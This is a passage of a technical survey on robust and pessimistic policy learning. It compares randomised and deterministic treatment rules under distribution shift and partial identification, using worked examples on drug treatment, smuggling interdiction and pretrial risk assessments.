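The best policy is to treat the severe patients and toss a coin for the mild ones. With equal numbers in each group, its worst-case survival is 60.5%, compared with 59% if everyone gets the drug. Tossing the coin therefore raises worst-case survival by 1.5 percentage points but, as calculated earlier, lowers survival by 2.5 points if nothing changes.

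Tossing a coin is useful because the hospital has to decide before it knows which treatment will get worse. If the hospital knew what would change, a coin toss would never be the best choice. For example, if survival with the drug fell by 16 percentage points among mild patients and nothing else changed, 74% would survive with the drug, 80% without it and 77% with a coin toss, so the hospital should stop using the drug.

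If the hospital could instead choose after seeing the new survival rates, the adversary would make both treatments equally bad for mild patients. It would take 13 points off the drug and 3 off the alternative, and 77% would survive under either. A hospital that tosses a coin is guaranteed the same 77%, so it loses nothing by choosing first. A hospital that always gives the drug loses 3 points by choosing first, because the adversary can predict its choice.

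Leaving the mild patients to the doctors would not provide the same protection. The doctors give vasopressin to 20% of them, so the adversary would lower the survival rate without the drug. Worst-case survival would be 0.82 − 0.8 × 0.16, or about 69%, which is lower than if every mild patient got the drug.

### Changes that affect both treatments

Choosing the treatment by coin flip helps because the adversary's total change is limited, so the more it worsens outcomes under one treatment, the less it can worsen them under the other. Many real changes do not involve this trade-off. A resistant infection may lower survival both with and without vasopressin, and the hospital then gains nothing by dividing its patients between the two.

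We can represent this by letting the adversary lower both outcomes by r at once, so that the size of a change is the larger of a and b instead of their sum. The policy then loses r for any q, so choosing the better treatment is always best. An intermediate option is to measure the change by its Euclidean size, √(a² + b²), which gives a loss of r√(q² + (1 − q)²). For mild patients and r = 0.16, the three measures lead to different policies.

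| Cost of a change | Worst case, always treat | Worst case, fair coin | Best probability of treatment | Worst case at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 74.0% | 77.0% | 50% | 77.0% |
| Euclidean | 74.0% | 73.7% | 75% | 74.9% |
| Larger of the two | 74.0% | 69.0% | 100% | 74.0% |

With the Euclidean cost, the best probability of taking the better action is

1/2 + |τ| / (2√(2r² − τ²))

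as long as |τ| is below r. It rises smoothly from 50% when the treatments are equally good to 100% when |τ| reaches r. The link with abstention is then lost, because the best policy no longer chooses between acting and tossing a fair coin. The benefit also shrinks from 3 points to less than 1.

An analyst cannot tell from a single hospital's data which cost is right, and has to judge whether the likely causes of change would affect one treatment or both. A faulty batch of the drug would affect only patients who receive it, whereas understaffing could affect everyone.

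### One budget for each group or one for all

Sawarni and colleagues define the ambiguity set by a single distance between the old and new distributions, but in their proof they take the worst case separately for each kind of patient, which gives the adversary a separate budget of r for each kind. If the adversary instead has one budget that only has to average r across all patients, it can concentrate on the groups that the policy treats with certainty.

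In the hospital example, the adversary could lower the survival rate of severe patients on the drug by 0.32 and leave the rate for mild patients unchanged. Severe patients make up half of all patients, so the average change is still 0.16, but the ranking of the policies changes.

| Policy | No change | Separate budgets | Pooled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 75.0% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
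| Treat the severe, toss a coin for the mild | 72.5% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 67.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

With a pooled budget, the policy that was best with separate budgets is the worst of the three. Randomising for only some groups doesn't help if the adversary can do all its damage in the others. The best policy randomises for everyone if the average size of the treatment effect is below r, and for no one otherwise. The average is 0.15 in this example, so randomising for everyone is slightly better.

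The formula also requires that outcomes have room to fall. Suppose a group's survival is 10% with the drug and 4% without it. An adversary with a budget of 0.16 can reduce both to zero, so every policy has a worst-case survival of zero and the worst case gives no reason to prefer one over another. The formula would instead give −6% for treatment and −1% for the coin, ranking the coin higher. Sawarni and colleagues assume elsewhere that outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but the duality argument in this proof does not impose this limit on the changed outcomes.

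### Robust Markov decision processes

In sequential decisions, whether randomising helps again depends on how the adversary's budget is divided. The robust version of pessimism described earlier gives each state-action pair its own budget, so its ambiguity set is called (s, a)-rectangular. In an s-rectangular set, each state has one budget that all its actions share.

Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, trace the field to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. With separate budgets for each action, the worst-case value of a state is

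Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) already includes the worst change for that action. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. This corresponds to the hospital where both treatments can lose r at once.

With a shared budget, the adversary must choose which actions to damage, and it can choose only after seeing their probabilities. If the next state is either survival or death, and r limits the total probability that the adversary can shift across both treatments, then for mild patients always treating still guarantees 74% and the coin still guarantees 77%. Proposition 4.3 therefore describes a one-step problem with an s-rectangular set, in which each kind of patient is a state.

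*Partial Policy Iteration for Robust MDPs* describes s-rectangular sets as often less conservative and more appropriate in practice. They are harder to compute with because the best policy may be random (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013). The paper's method breaks each s-rectangular calculation into a series of simpler ones with separate budgets for each action. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) shows that, for Wasserstein and several other kinds of ambiguity set, one can find a robust policy by solving a sequence of single-stage convex problems.

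A budget pooled across states removes this rectangular structure. Finding the best robust policy for an arbitrary ambiguity set is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Rectangular sets make the calculation manageable, but they can exaggerate the danger because they let the adversary choose the worst change for each state independently. A hidden factor such as a patient's general frailty would affect many states in related ways.

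Sharing budgets across states and actions does not by itself make randomising worthwhile. Gu and colleagues attach the budgets to a small number of factors that many states and actions have in common. In their model, the worst version of each factor is the same whatever the policy does next, so mixing actions cannot change the adversary's choice. Their policies do randomise, but because of a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The penalty makes each action's probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(ηQ(s, a)), where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. This would happen even without an adversary.

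### When a random decision reduces risk

An investor who fears that one of two funds will do badly can put half the money into each. But a patient either gets vasopressin in a given hour or does not, so a hospital can spread its risk only by giving the drug to some patients and not others. *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2019) examines when randomising helps with such indivisible choices.

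Randomising usually doesn't help a decision-maker who knows the probabilities of all outcomes. It doesn't help someone who maximises the average outcome, and Delage and colleagues show that the same is true for several common measures of risk. These include conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, up to a chosen share of all cases. Exceptions include measures that penalise squared shortfalls below the average.

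The answer changes when the probabilities are unknown. Delage and colleagues prove that, for every ambiguity-averse risk measure that meets a mild continuity condition, there is a problem in which a randomised decision beats every deterministic one. Their theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are.

In one of their examples, a manager has to choose one of five projects, each with a low and a high possible return. An adversary can make the low returns more likely, using a budget that all the projects share. The best single project, project 1, guarantees an expected return of $0.50 million. Choosing projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23% guarantees $1.48 million. This mix returns about $2.3 million on average when nothing changes, and its probabilities are balanced so that the adversary can remove only about $0.8 million whichever of the three projects it attacks.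 The working paper names project 5 as the best single choice, but by the paper's own formula that project could lose $0.51 million.

### How often randomising helps

Sadana and Delage (2020) provide a more systematic test in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*. They study an agency that can close a limited number of routes in a network to reduce smuggling. The smugglers see which routes are closed and send as much as they can along the others. The agency does not know how much each route can carry and wants to limit the flow under the worst distribution of capacities.

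The smugglers act after the agency has drawn its plan, so randomising does not deceive them. It protects only against the unknown capacities, because the imagined adversary picks the distribution of those capacities before the agency draws its plan. The smugglers do not need to randomise, since they can divide their goods among several routes.

Sadana and Delage generated 100 problems for each of six levels of ambiguity, using a small network in which the agency could close one route. Each problem had 20 capacity scenarios. The measure was conditional value at risk over the worst 95% of cases, which is close to a plain average. With no ambiguity, randomising never helped. At the highest level, where the adversary could choose any distribution over the 20 scenarios, randomising made no difference in 78 problems and improved the worst case by less than 1% in another 14. In the remaining 8,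 the average improvement was 4.67%.

Sadana and Delage then tested the plans for those 8 problems on 100,000 new scenarios from the distribution that had generated the original 20. The random plan did better in all 8, with 19% lower risk on average. This suggests that randomising can protect against having too little data as well as against a deliberate worst case. But they left out the other 92 problems because the two kinds of plan were too similar there, so the 19% does not describe a typical problem. For most of these networks, an agency could have closed one route with certainty and lost little or nothing.

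### Ambiguity sets based on relative probabilities

Instead of the Wasserstein distance, many robust methods for policy learning use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the relative probabilities of outcomes change and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If every treated patient in the records survived, an adversary limited by Wasserstein distance could introduce deaths, but one limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence could not, because multiplying a probability of zero by any finite factor leaves it at zero.

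Wang and colleagues use this divergence in their method for changes in outcomes, with a separate limit for each kind of case. The worst-case average outcome of an action is

max over α > 0 of { −α log E[exp(−Y/α) | x] − αr }.

They estimate this value with a doubly robust method and prove that the regret of the learned policy falls as 1/√n, the best possible rate. The loss now depends on how variable an action's outcomes are. At r = 0.104, an adversary can lower a survival rate of 90% by 16 points, to 74%, and a rate of 80% by about 20 points, to about 60%. This set can therefore change the ranking of deterministic policies, unlike the Wasserstein set in Proposition 4.3.

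The policies that Wang and colleagues learn never randomise, because their class contains only rules that assign one action to each case. Randomising could help in their setting, but the benefit depends on how a patient's two potential outcomes are related, which cannot be determined from the records. When r is small, the worst case lies about √(2r) standard deviations below the average. Choosing the treatment with a fair coin replaces one potential outcome with the average of the two. If the two are independent and equally variable, this reduces the standard deviation by 29%, and the gap between the average and the worst case shrinks by the same proportion. If the same patients would do well or badly under both treatments, randomising gives no protection.

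*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) places a single limit on the combined change in cases and outcomes. This suits a company entering a new market, where both customers and their preferences may differ. The paper's examples also use deterministic policies, such as a rule that sets one price for each combination of product features. Under the single limit, the adversary can distribute the allowed change as it chooses, and can also make the most vulnerable kinds of case more common. Wang and colleagues consider the single limit unnecessarily cautious when only outcomes can change, because it protects the policy against changes that will not happen.

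### Choosing the size of the change

All of these methods require a value for r, and collecting more records from the old environment does not help determine it. Blanchet and colleagues suggest estimating it from differences between past environments. For the August 2006 primary election in Michigan, they use differences between cities to prepare a policy for encouraging people to vote in a new city. This works if the next change resembles the earlier ones.

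In their alternative, the analyst decides how much value to risk giving up, then takes the largest r for which the best worst-case value stays within that amount of the best ordinary value. In the hospital, the best ordinary survival is 75% and the best worst case at r = 0.16 is 60.5%, so choosing this r means accepting a possible loss of 14.5 points. If nothing changes, the robust policy loses only 2.5 points.

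A rough value of r may be enough to apply Proposition 4.3. The hospital should treat everyone if r is below 0.10, toss a coin for mild patients if it is between 0.10 and 0.20, and toss a coin for everyone if it is higher. An analyst who is confident that r lies between 0.12 and 0.18 does not need a more precise value. Near a threshold, however, a small increase in r can move a whole group of patients from certain treatment to a coin toss.

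### A lottery for the individual patient

A patient who enters the lottery still receives only one treatment. Before the draw, a mild patient's chance of survival is at least 77% under any permitted change. After the draw, randomising no longer protects the patient if the change makes the assigned treatment worse.

This creates a commitment problem. Suppose the coin assigns a patient to no vasopressin. Worst-case survival is now 64% without the drug and 74% with it, so a doctor who applies the same criterion again would ignore the coin and give the drug. If every doctor did this, all mild patients would get vasopressin and the protection from randomising would disappear. Delage and colleagues report that economists broadly agree that randomising should not help people who see the result before they decide. In some theories, it can help people who commit in advance to following the result.

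The best defence of the lottery is that the hospital is responsible for all its patients. Among 100 mild patients, assigning treatment by coin flip guarantees an expected 77 survivors, while treating everyone guarantees 74. The hospital could get the same guarantee without a coin by treating only patients with odd admission numbers, as long as no change in outcomes could be correlated with those numbers.

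Treating the lottery as an average can mislead if the decision-maker also cares about bad luck. Sadana and Delage show this with two tunnels and a bridge, and the following capacities fit their example. Each tunnel normally carries 10 units of smuggled goods and the bridge carries 9. Repairs will cut one tunnel to 6, but the agency does not know which, and there is a 50% chance that snow will cut the bridge to 5. The agency can close two routes. If it closes the bridge and a randomly chosen tunnel, the flow is 10 or 6 with equal probability. If it closes both tunnels, the flow is 9 or 5 with equal probability, which is clearly better. But an analyst who first averages over the agency's coin toss would record the random plan as a steady 8, and could prefer it to a plan whose flow reaches 9 half the time. Average survival avoids this error because the order of averaging does not change the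 result.

According to the records, the 50 untreated patients have an 80% chance of survival instead of 90%, so the hospital should expect five more deaths among them if nothing changes. The main ethical difficulty is still that the hospital would have to justify those deaths by a change it only suspects. The lottery would at least help to detect such a change, since it produces new records of both treatments with a known propensity of 0.5. If every mild patient got the drug, the hospital would have no current untreated patients to compare them with.

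## Worst-case value or worst-case regret

The worst case can be defined by value or by regret. Pessimism and the robust methods choose the option with the highest guaranteed value, while *minimax regret* chooses the one with the smallest worst-case loss relative to whichever option turns out to be best. The two criteria can lead to opposite actions from the same records, and abstention bonuses and baselines create further disagreements.

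### Five rules for three groups

Suppose the records give these estimates of the average outcome in three groups of patients, and the true averages lie within the limits shown.

| Group | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.20 |
| B | 0.500 ± 0.01 | 0.505 ± 0.01 |
| C | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.25 |

Five rules give the following answers when the abstention bonus is 0.06 and the baseline policy has a known value of 0.49 in every group.

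| Rule | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 0 |
| Pessimism | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 0 |
| Abstention bonus, applied to the estimates | Abstain | Abstain | Action 0 |
| Defer unless a lower limit beats the baseline | Defer | Action 1 | Defer |
| Minimax regret | Action 1 for 73% | Action 1 for 62.5% | Action 1 for 20% |

In group A, action 1 has the higher estimate but much wider limits. The greedy rule chooses action 1, while the pessimistic rule chooses action 0 because its lower limit is higher (0.48 versus 0.40). The bonus rule ignores the limits and abstains wherever the estimates differ by less than 0.12.

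The bonus rule and the deferral rule give opposite answers in groups B and C because the bonus rule abstains when effects are small and the deferral rule defers when data are scarce. In group B, the estimates are precise enough to put action 1 above the baseline, so the deferral rule acts, but the bonus rule abstains because the two actions differ by only 0.005. In group C, the bonus rule acts because the estimates are 0.30 apart, but they are so imprecise that the deferral rule leaves the case to the baseline.

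In group C, action 0 has a value between 0.45 and 0.95, so deferring to a baseline with value 0.49 gains at most 0.04 and could lose up to 0.46. If the baseline's value were 0.44, the deferral rule would act in all three groups and make the same choices as pessimism.

### How scarce data affect the abstaining learner

The bonus rule in the table uses only the estimates, but the two-stage learner of Sawarni and colleagues also depends on the amount of data. It can abstain only where near-optimal policies disagree, and the margin for counting a policy as near-optimal grows with fewer records or weaker overlap.

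Suppose the three groups are equally common, a fair coin assigned the actions, the estimates above are the true averages, the unstated constant in the allowance is one, and δ is 0.05. A policy that differs from the best one only in group C then typically leaves the near-optimal set at about 2,500 records, while one that differs only in group B stays until about 12 million. Beyond about 12 million records, the learner chooses action 1 in group B, although an ideal abstaining policy would still receive the bonus there.

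Even with fewer than 2,500 records, the learner would usually act in group C. Abstaining there scores an average of 0.55 + 0.06 = 0.61 in the second half of the data, compared with 0.70 for action 0. The full learner therefore tends to abstain where the effect looks small and its sign is also uncertain.

### The share that balances two mistakes

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, contrasts two criteria for people who cannot credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. Maximin ranks actions by their lowest possible value, as pessimism does within the limits in the table. Minimax regret ranks them by the most they could fall short of the best action.

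Suppose the effect of action 1 lies between −L and U, where both numbers are positive, and the hospital gives action 1 to a share q of the group. If the true effect is U, the patients who missed out cost the hospital (1 − q)U. If it is −L, the patients who received action 1 cost it qL. Raising q reduces one of these losses and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

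(1 − q)U = qL, which gives q = U / (U + L).

The largest possible regret is then UL/(U + L). In group A, the effect is at least 0.40 − 0.52 = −0.12 and at most 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, so 73% of patients get action 1 and regret cannot exceed 0.087. Regret could reach 0.12 if everyone got action 1, and 0.32 if everyone got action 0, as they do under pessimism. The other two shares follow from the same calculation, with effects between −0.015 and 0.025 in group B and between −0.80 and 0.20 in group C.

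Manski defends such mixtures because they avoid relying entirely on one action that could be a mistake. Maximin never yields a mixture here, because both actions can have their lowest values at once. Minimax regret yields one even without an adversary with a shared budget, which the lottery in the Wasserstein game needed.

If everyone in a group has to get the same action, minimax regret chooses action 1 when U is larger than L, which means the midpoint of the range is positive. With symmetrical limits, that midpoint is the difference between the estimates, so minimax regret makes the same choices as the greedy rule and may take a gamble that pessimism avoids. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar midpoint rule for outcomes on an ordered scale, where even a randomised trial generally only bounds the share of patients who benefit.

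### When more records do not help

If the limits in the table came from sampling error, more records would narrow them. Under *partial identification*, some uncertainty remains even with unlimited data. This happens in the invented hospital if we stop assuming that the doctors' choices were unrelated to how the patients would have fared.

Of the 100 mild patients, 18 received vasopressin and survived. Another 80 did not receive it, and the records don't show how many of them would have survived with it. If every mild patient got the drug, survival could be from 18% to 98%. If none did, it would be between 64% and 84%. The drug's effect on survival is therefore between −66 and +34 percentage points, and a million records with the same proportions would give the same range.

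Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. With two actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the range for the effect is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, so the doctors' records alone can never show which treatment is better.

Maximin leaves the mild patients untreated, since their worst-case survival is 64% without treatment and 18% with it. Minimax regret treats 34% of them. Among severe patients, maximin treats everyone, while minimax regret treats 60% because the effect lies between −40 and +60 points. In both groups, maximin recommends what the doctors mostly did, because its lower limit counts every patient who did not receive an option as a death under that option. This lowers the estimate for whichever option the doctors used less often.

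Further assumptions can narrow the range. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians imply survival rates of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1 under a treatment. If the survival rate would be the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. That assumption would fail if one clinician saw sicker patients, and Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as assumptions become stronger.

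### Evidence from another country

Most real decisions involve both sampling error and partial identification. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2026) considers a government that has no data on a policy's effect at home but can read studies from elsewhere. It uses 14 randomised trials of job training in eight countries to work out decisions for Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru.

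Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) use this problem as their main example in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. The government assumes that the policy's effects are similar in similar countries. The effect at home is then within a known distance k of the effect in the most similar country, where a study produced a normally distributed estimate with standard error σ. Better studies would reduce σ but not k. Montiel Olea and colleagues examine three standard ways to choose a rule, and each has a problem.

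*Admissibility* is the least demanding criterion. A rule is admissible unless some other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. When data can reveal the effect's sign, the criterion eliminates many bad rules, including a coin toss that ignores the data. Under partial identification, it eliminates no rules, not even one that adopts the policy only after discouraging results.

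To see why, suppose a second rule is never worse than the first. Over some range of true effects abroad, the effect at home could be positive or negative. The second rule must adopt the policy at least as often as the first if the effect at home is positive, and no more often if it is negative. The two rules must therefore adopt the policy equally often throughout this range, and with normally distributed estimates only identical rules can do so.

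Maximin has the opposite problem, because it recommends keeping the status quo whatever the studies find. The status quo has a known value of zero, and the new policy might be harmful. Any rule that sometimes adopts the policy has negative expected value in the states where the policy is harmful, so no rule can guarantee more than never adopting it. This holds even when unlimited data would reveal the policy's effect. If the status quo could be arbitrarily bad too, maximin typically ranks all rules equally.

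Pessimism as described earlier can still be useful despite this result. Montiel Olea and colleagues apply maximin before seeing the data, and their worst case covers every state possible at the outset. Pessimism first uses the data to exclude states that fit the data poorly, then takes the worst of the remaining ones. In group B, excluding those states was enough for pessimism to recommend action 1.

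### How much to hedge

Minimax regret does use the data, but it may not give a unique answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that if k is large enough relative to σ, infinitely many rules minimise worst-case regret. Some of these rules depend on the same weighted combination of the estimates and never become less likely to adopt the policy as that combination rises. Under the paper's conditions, all such rules must randomise for some results. If the upper limit on the effect also changes smoothly around zero, a rule that adopts the policy whenever a weighted combination of the estimates exceeds a fixed cutoff cannot be optimal, whatever the weights.

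They give two optimal rules for the example. Let Y be the estimate from the most similar country. The *least-randomising rule* treats nobody if Y is below −ρ, everybody if it is above ρ, and the share (Y + ρ)/(2ρ) in between. The cutoff ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k · (2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. One version of this equation in the paper has the sign reversed. The other rule, which comes from earlier work by Stoye and Yata, treats the share Φ(Y/s), with s = √(2k²/π − σ²).

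In their numerical example, k is 18.75 and σ is 3.9, so ρ is almost exactly 18.75 and s is about 14.4.

| Estimate | Possible effect at home, taking the estimate as exact | Least-randomising rule | Stoye and Yata's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −13.75 to 23.75 | 63.3% treated | 63.5% treated |
| 20 | 1.25 to 38.75 | 100% treated | 92% treated |

An estimate of 5 gives the same share as U/(U + L), because σ is small compared with k. With an estimate of 20, Stoye and Yata's rule still withholds the policy from 8% of people, although the whole range is above zero. Both rules have a worst-case regret of k/2, or about 9.4, which occurs when the true effect abroad is zero and the effect at home is as far from zero as possible. For almost every other true effect abroad, the least-randomising rule has the lower regret in this example. It also randomises less often than any other optimal rule within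 a broad class of symmetrical rules.

Randomising becomes unnecessary when the estimate is noisy. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) give the simplest form of the condition, which is that the best rule follows the sign of the estimate if k is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the standard error. With σ = 3.9, a government could treat everyone after any positive estimate if k is below 4.9. If k were 6, it would randomise only for estimates between about −4.5 and 4.5. A noisy estimate already makes the decision hard to predict for any given true effect, so the rule needs less deliberate randomisation.

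The condition always holds when k is zero. So if the limits for groups A, B and C reflect only normally distributed sampling error, minimax regret gives the greedy choices 1, 1 and 0. The fractional shares in the first comparison apply if the limits are fixed and the estimates would not change in another sample. Pessimism subtracts an allowance in both cases.

The same formula can show how much hidden confounding a decision should tolerate. Suppose a treatment's estimated benefit is one standard error above zero. A conventional sensitivity analysis stops supporting the treatment once confounding could shift the estimate by one standard error, since the true effect might then be negative. The least-randomising rule still prescribes treating everyone until the possible shift reaches about 1.46 standard errors.

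Qiu and Stoye apply the theory to a Colombian programme that subsidises higher education for students who meet requirements on ability and family wealth. They ask whether the government should raise the minimum ability score. Data on students near the old minimum suggest a loss of about $6,350 for each student who would no longer qualify, with a standard error of about $1,100. A higher minimum would also exclude students further from the old one, for whom the effect might differ. Qiu and Stoye consider three limits on how quickly the effect can change with ability.

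For an increase of 8 points, the rule keeps the old minimum under all three limits. For an increase of 38 points under the loosest limit, k is about $12,200, so raising the minimum might save money, and the rule raises it with probability 24%. Qiu and Stoye call their choice of limits ad hoc, and they assume that the standard error and the distribution of students are known exactly.

Ishihara and Kitagawa consider only rules that never randomise, which are easier to administer and treat everyone in the population alike. They conclude that this restriction does not substantially increase worst-case regret, but in the example above regret rises by a third, from 9.4 to about 12.5.

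Finding the best rule is harder with many estimates or an irregular range of possible effects. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews a result by Yata that reduces a large class of such problems to a search for a single hardest case. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, develop large-sample approximations in which σ and k shrink together.

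### Squaring the regret

Ordinary minimax regret averages the loss over repeated samples, so a certain loss of 0.01 counts the same as a 10% chance of losing 0.10. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) squares the regret before averaging, so the certain loss counts as 0.0001 and the gamble as 0.001, ten times as much.

Under this criterion, the best rule always treats a fraction of the population, however narrow the range of possible effects and however precise the estimate. The fraction is

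exp(2at) / (1 + exp(2at)),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. The multiplier a is 1.23 if unlimited data would reveal the effect, and falls as the range of possible effects widens relative to the standard error. When t is 1, a multiplier of 1.23 means treating 92% of people, and a multiplier of 0.5 means treating 73%.

Squared regret differs most from ordinary minimax regret when partial identification is mild. The ordinary minimax regret rule is then to treat everyone after any positive result, however weak, so a slightly different sample could reverse the decision for the whole population. With squared regret, the fraction of people treated changes gradually. Kitagawa and colleagues cite work by Hayashi that derives this kind of aversion to regret from axioms about choice.

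### The case for maximin

Maximin also has an axiomatic defence. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Under one axiom, the preference between two options never reverses when each is mixed with the same sure outcome in the same proportions. Under another, a mixture of two equally attractive options is at least as attractive as either.

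The theorem does not specify which distributions to consider. A person who considers only distributions that fit the records well can satisfy the axioms and still learn from data, so the axioms do not require keeping the status quo whatever the evidence. Manski also thinks that theorems of this kind help to interpret choices but doubts that they can settle what to do.

Maximin has a clear advantage in consistency, because the minimax-regret ranking of two treatments can change when a third becomes available. Suppose a hospital has to choose one treatment for everyone. Treatment P has a survival rate of 50% for any infection. Treatment Q has a rate of 60% if the infection is sensitive to drugs and 42% if it is resistant. At worst, P's survival rate is 10 percentage points below Q's, and Q's is 8 points below P's, so Q is the minimax-regret choice.

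Adding treatment R, with survival of 30% for a sensitive infection and 65% for a resistant one, raises the best possible survival for a resistant infection from 50% to 65%. Worst-case regret is then 15 points for P, 23 for Q and 30 for R. Minimax regret switches from Q to P, although nothing about P or Q has changed and the hospital doesn't use R. Maximin picks P with or without R. A hospital that minimises worst-case regret therefore has to justify its list of alternatives as well as its estimates.

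### Causing harm and failing to help

Doctors have an ethical reason to give extra weight to bad outcomes if they consider it worse to kill a patient with a treatment than to let one die for lack of it. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, express this asymmetry as a utility that depends on both potential outcomes. Both are needed to define whether a treatment is useful, saving a patient who would otherwise have died, or harmful, killing one who would otherwise have survived.

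In the invented hospital, under the original assumptions, 90% of mild patients survive with vasopressin and 80% without it. Perhaps the drug saves 10% and harms no one, or perhaps it saves 20% and harms 10%. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish between these cases, since nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. If h is the share harmed and each harm counts w times as much as a life saved, treating everyone changes the average utility by

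0.10 − (w − 1)h, where h is between 0 and 0.10.

If w is 1, the unknown h drops out and treatment is clearly better. For larger w, the choice depends on which comparison policy the hospital uses when it minimises the largest possible loss.

| Comparison policy | When to treat mild patients |
|---|---|
| Treat no one | If w is below 2 |
| The best policy for someone who knows h | If w is below 3 |
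| Treat everyone | For any w |

With w = 2.5, a hospital that compares its policy with treating no one withholds the drug, while one that minimises regret against the best policy gives it to everyone. Ben-Michael and colleagues found similar disagreements in real data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, where the learned rules varied substantially with the weight on harm and the comparison policy. Rules that reduced the largest possible share of patients harmed increased the largest possible share whom doctors failed to save.

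A duty not to harm is therefore a good reason to weight harms more heavily and to compare a new policy with leaving patients alone. It is a weaker reason to apply maximin to every uncertainty, because maximin would also reject a treatment over remote possibilities that have little to do with the harm it might cause.

### Risk scores before trial

If the comparison policy has a known value, maximising the worst-case value and minimising the worst-case regret relative to that policy select the same policy, because subtracting a constant does not change how policies rank. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to look for improvements to a risk assessment from Dane County, Wisconsin, which gives points for facts such as pending charges and previous convictions. Judges consult the assessment when they set conditions for pretrial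 release.

The assessment flags anyone with at least four points as at raised risk of a new violent offence. Because this rule is fixed, people with the same score were either all flagged or all not flagged. There is therefore no overlap, and we cannot learn what a different cutoff would do by weighting the records. The researchers did have a randomised experiment with 1,891 cases, in which the judge saw the assessment in about half. It shows how the assessment affected people with each score, but only with the flag that the existing rule gave them.

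To extrapolate, the researchers assumed that the effect of showing the judge the assessment, with or without a flag, changes gradually with the number of points. They set the maximum rate of change at three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates. The estimates hardly varied among people without a flag, so they were informative about removing the flag from people with four or five points. But they jumped between five and six points among people with a flag, so they provided almost no information about flagging people with fewer than four. The method could therefore justify a more lenient cutoff but not a stricter one.

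The recommendation depends on how bad a violent offence is considered relative to a flag, which can lead to detention. If an offence is considered less than 11 times as bad, the safe policy raises the cutoff from four points to six, which reduces the number of people flagged by 95%. Otherwise, it keeps the existing cutoff. The researchers calculated that the change was safe at 80% confidence, a lower standard than the usual 95%.

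The researchers acknowledge that measuring regret against the best possible policy would be less conservative. Their method can miss real improvements. In their simple artificial example, the safe policy improved outcomes by 2.5%, while the best policy would have improved them by 4.2%. Like the tests against a baseline described earlier, the method protects only the average outcome.

When the researchers attached the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of to the flag, they found no new flagging rule that was safely better, even at low confidence levels. They also examined the separate table that recommends cash bail or release on a signed promise. The table combines two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of new crimes and the other for the risk of failing to appear in court. Only three people with a new-crime score of 3 had received a cash bail recommendation, and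 only two with a failure-to-appear score of 2. The estimated effects of recommending bail were small and uncertain, and the safe policy left the table unchanged.

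## Whether penalising uncertainty beats acting on the best estimate

Pessimism can miss a good action that rarely appears in the data. The greedy rule can still choose that action, and there are both theoretical and experimental reasons to omit the uncertainty penalty.

### One formula for three rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare pessimism with its alternatives in the simplest setting, with one kind of case and k actions. Researchers call this a bandit problem and the actions arms, after the levers of slot machines. A *confidence-adjusted index rule* picks the arm with the highest value of

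μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ,

where μ̂ᵢ is the average outcome of arm i in the data and nᵢ is its number of records. A negative α gives pessimism and zero gives the greedy rule. A positive α gives optimism, which favours arms with few records. In the earlier example, treatment A averaged 0.8 over 5 patients and treatment B averaged 0.6 over 1,000. With α = −1, the indices are 0.35 and 0.57, so the rule picks B. For any α above about −0.48, it picks A.

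Optimism is common in online learning, where trying an uncertain action produces new data. It has no such benefit with fixed data, but Xiao and colleagues prove that its worst case is still about as good as pessimism's. If n_min is the number of records of the least-sampled arm, no rule can guarantee an average regret below the order of 1/√n_min. Every index rule comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit, whatever the sign of α, as long as the adjustment is no larger than a standard confidence allowance.

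An invented example shows why. Arm 1 has 10,000 records and a true mean of 0.5. Arm 2 has 4 records, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table gives each rule's average regret over repeated data sets.

| Rule | Arm 2 has a true mean of 0.8 | Arm 2 has a true mean of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (α = −1) | 0.194 | 0.017 |
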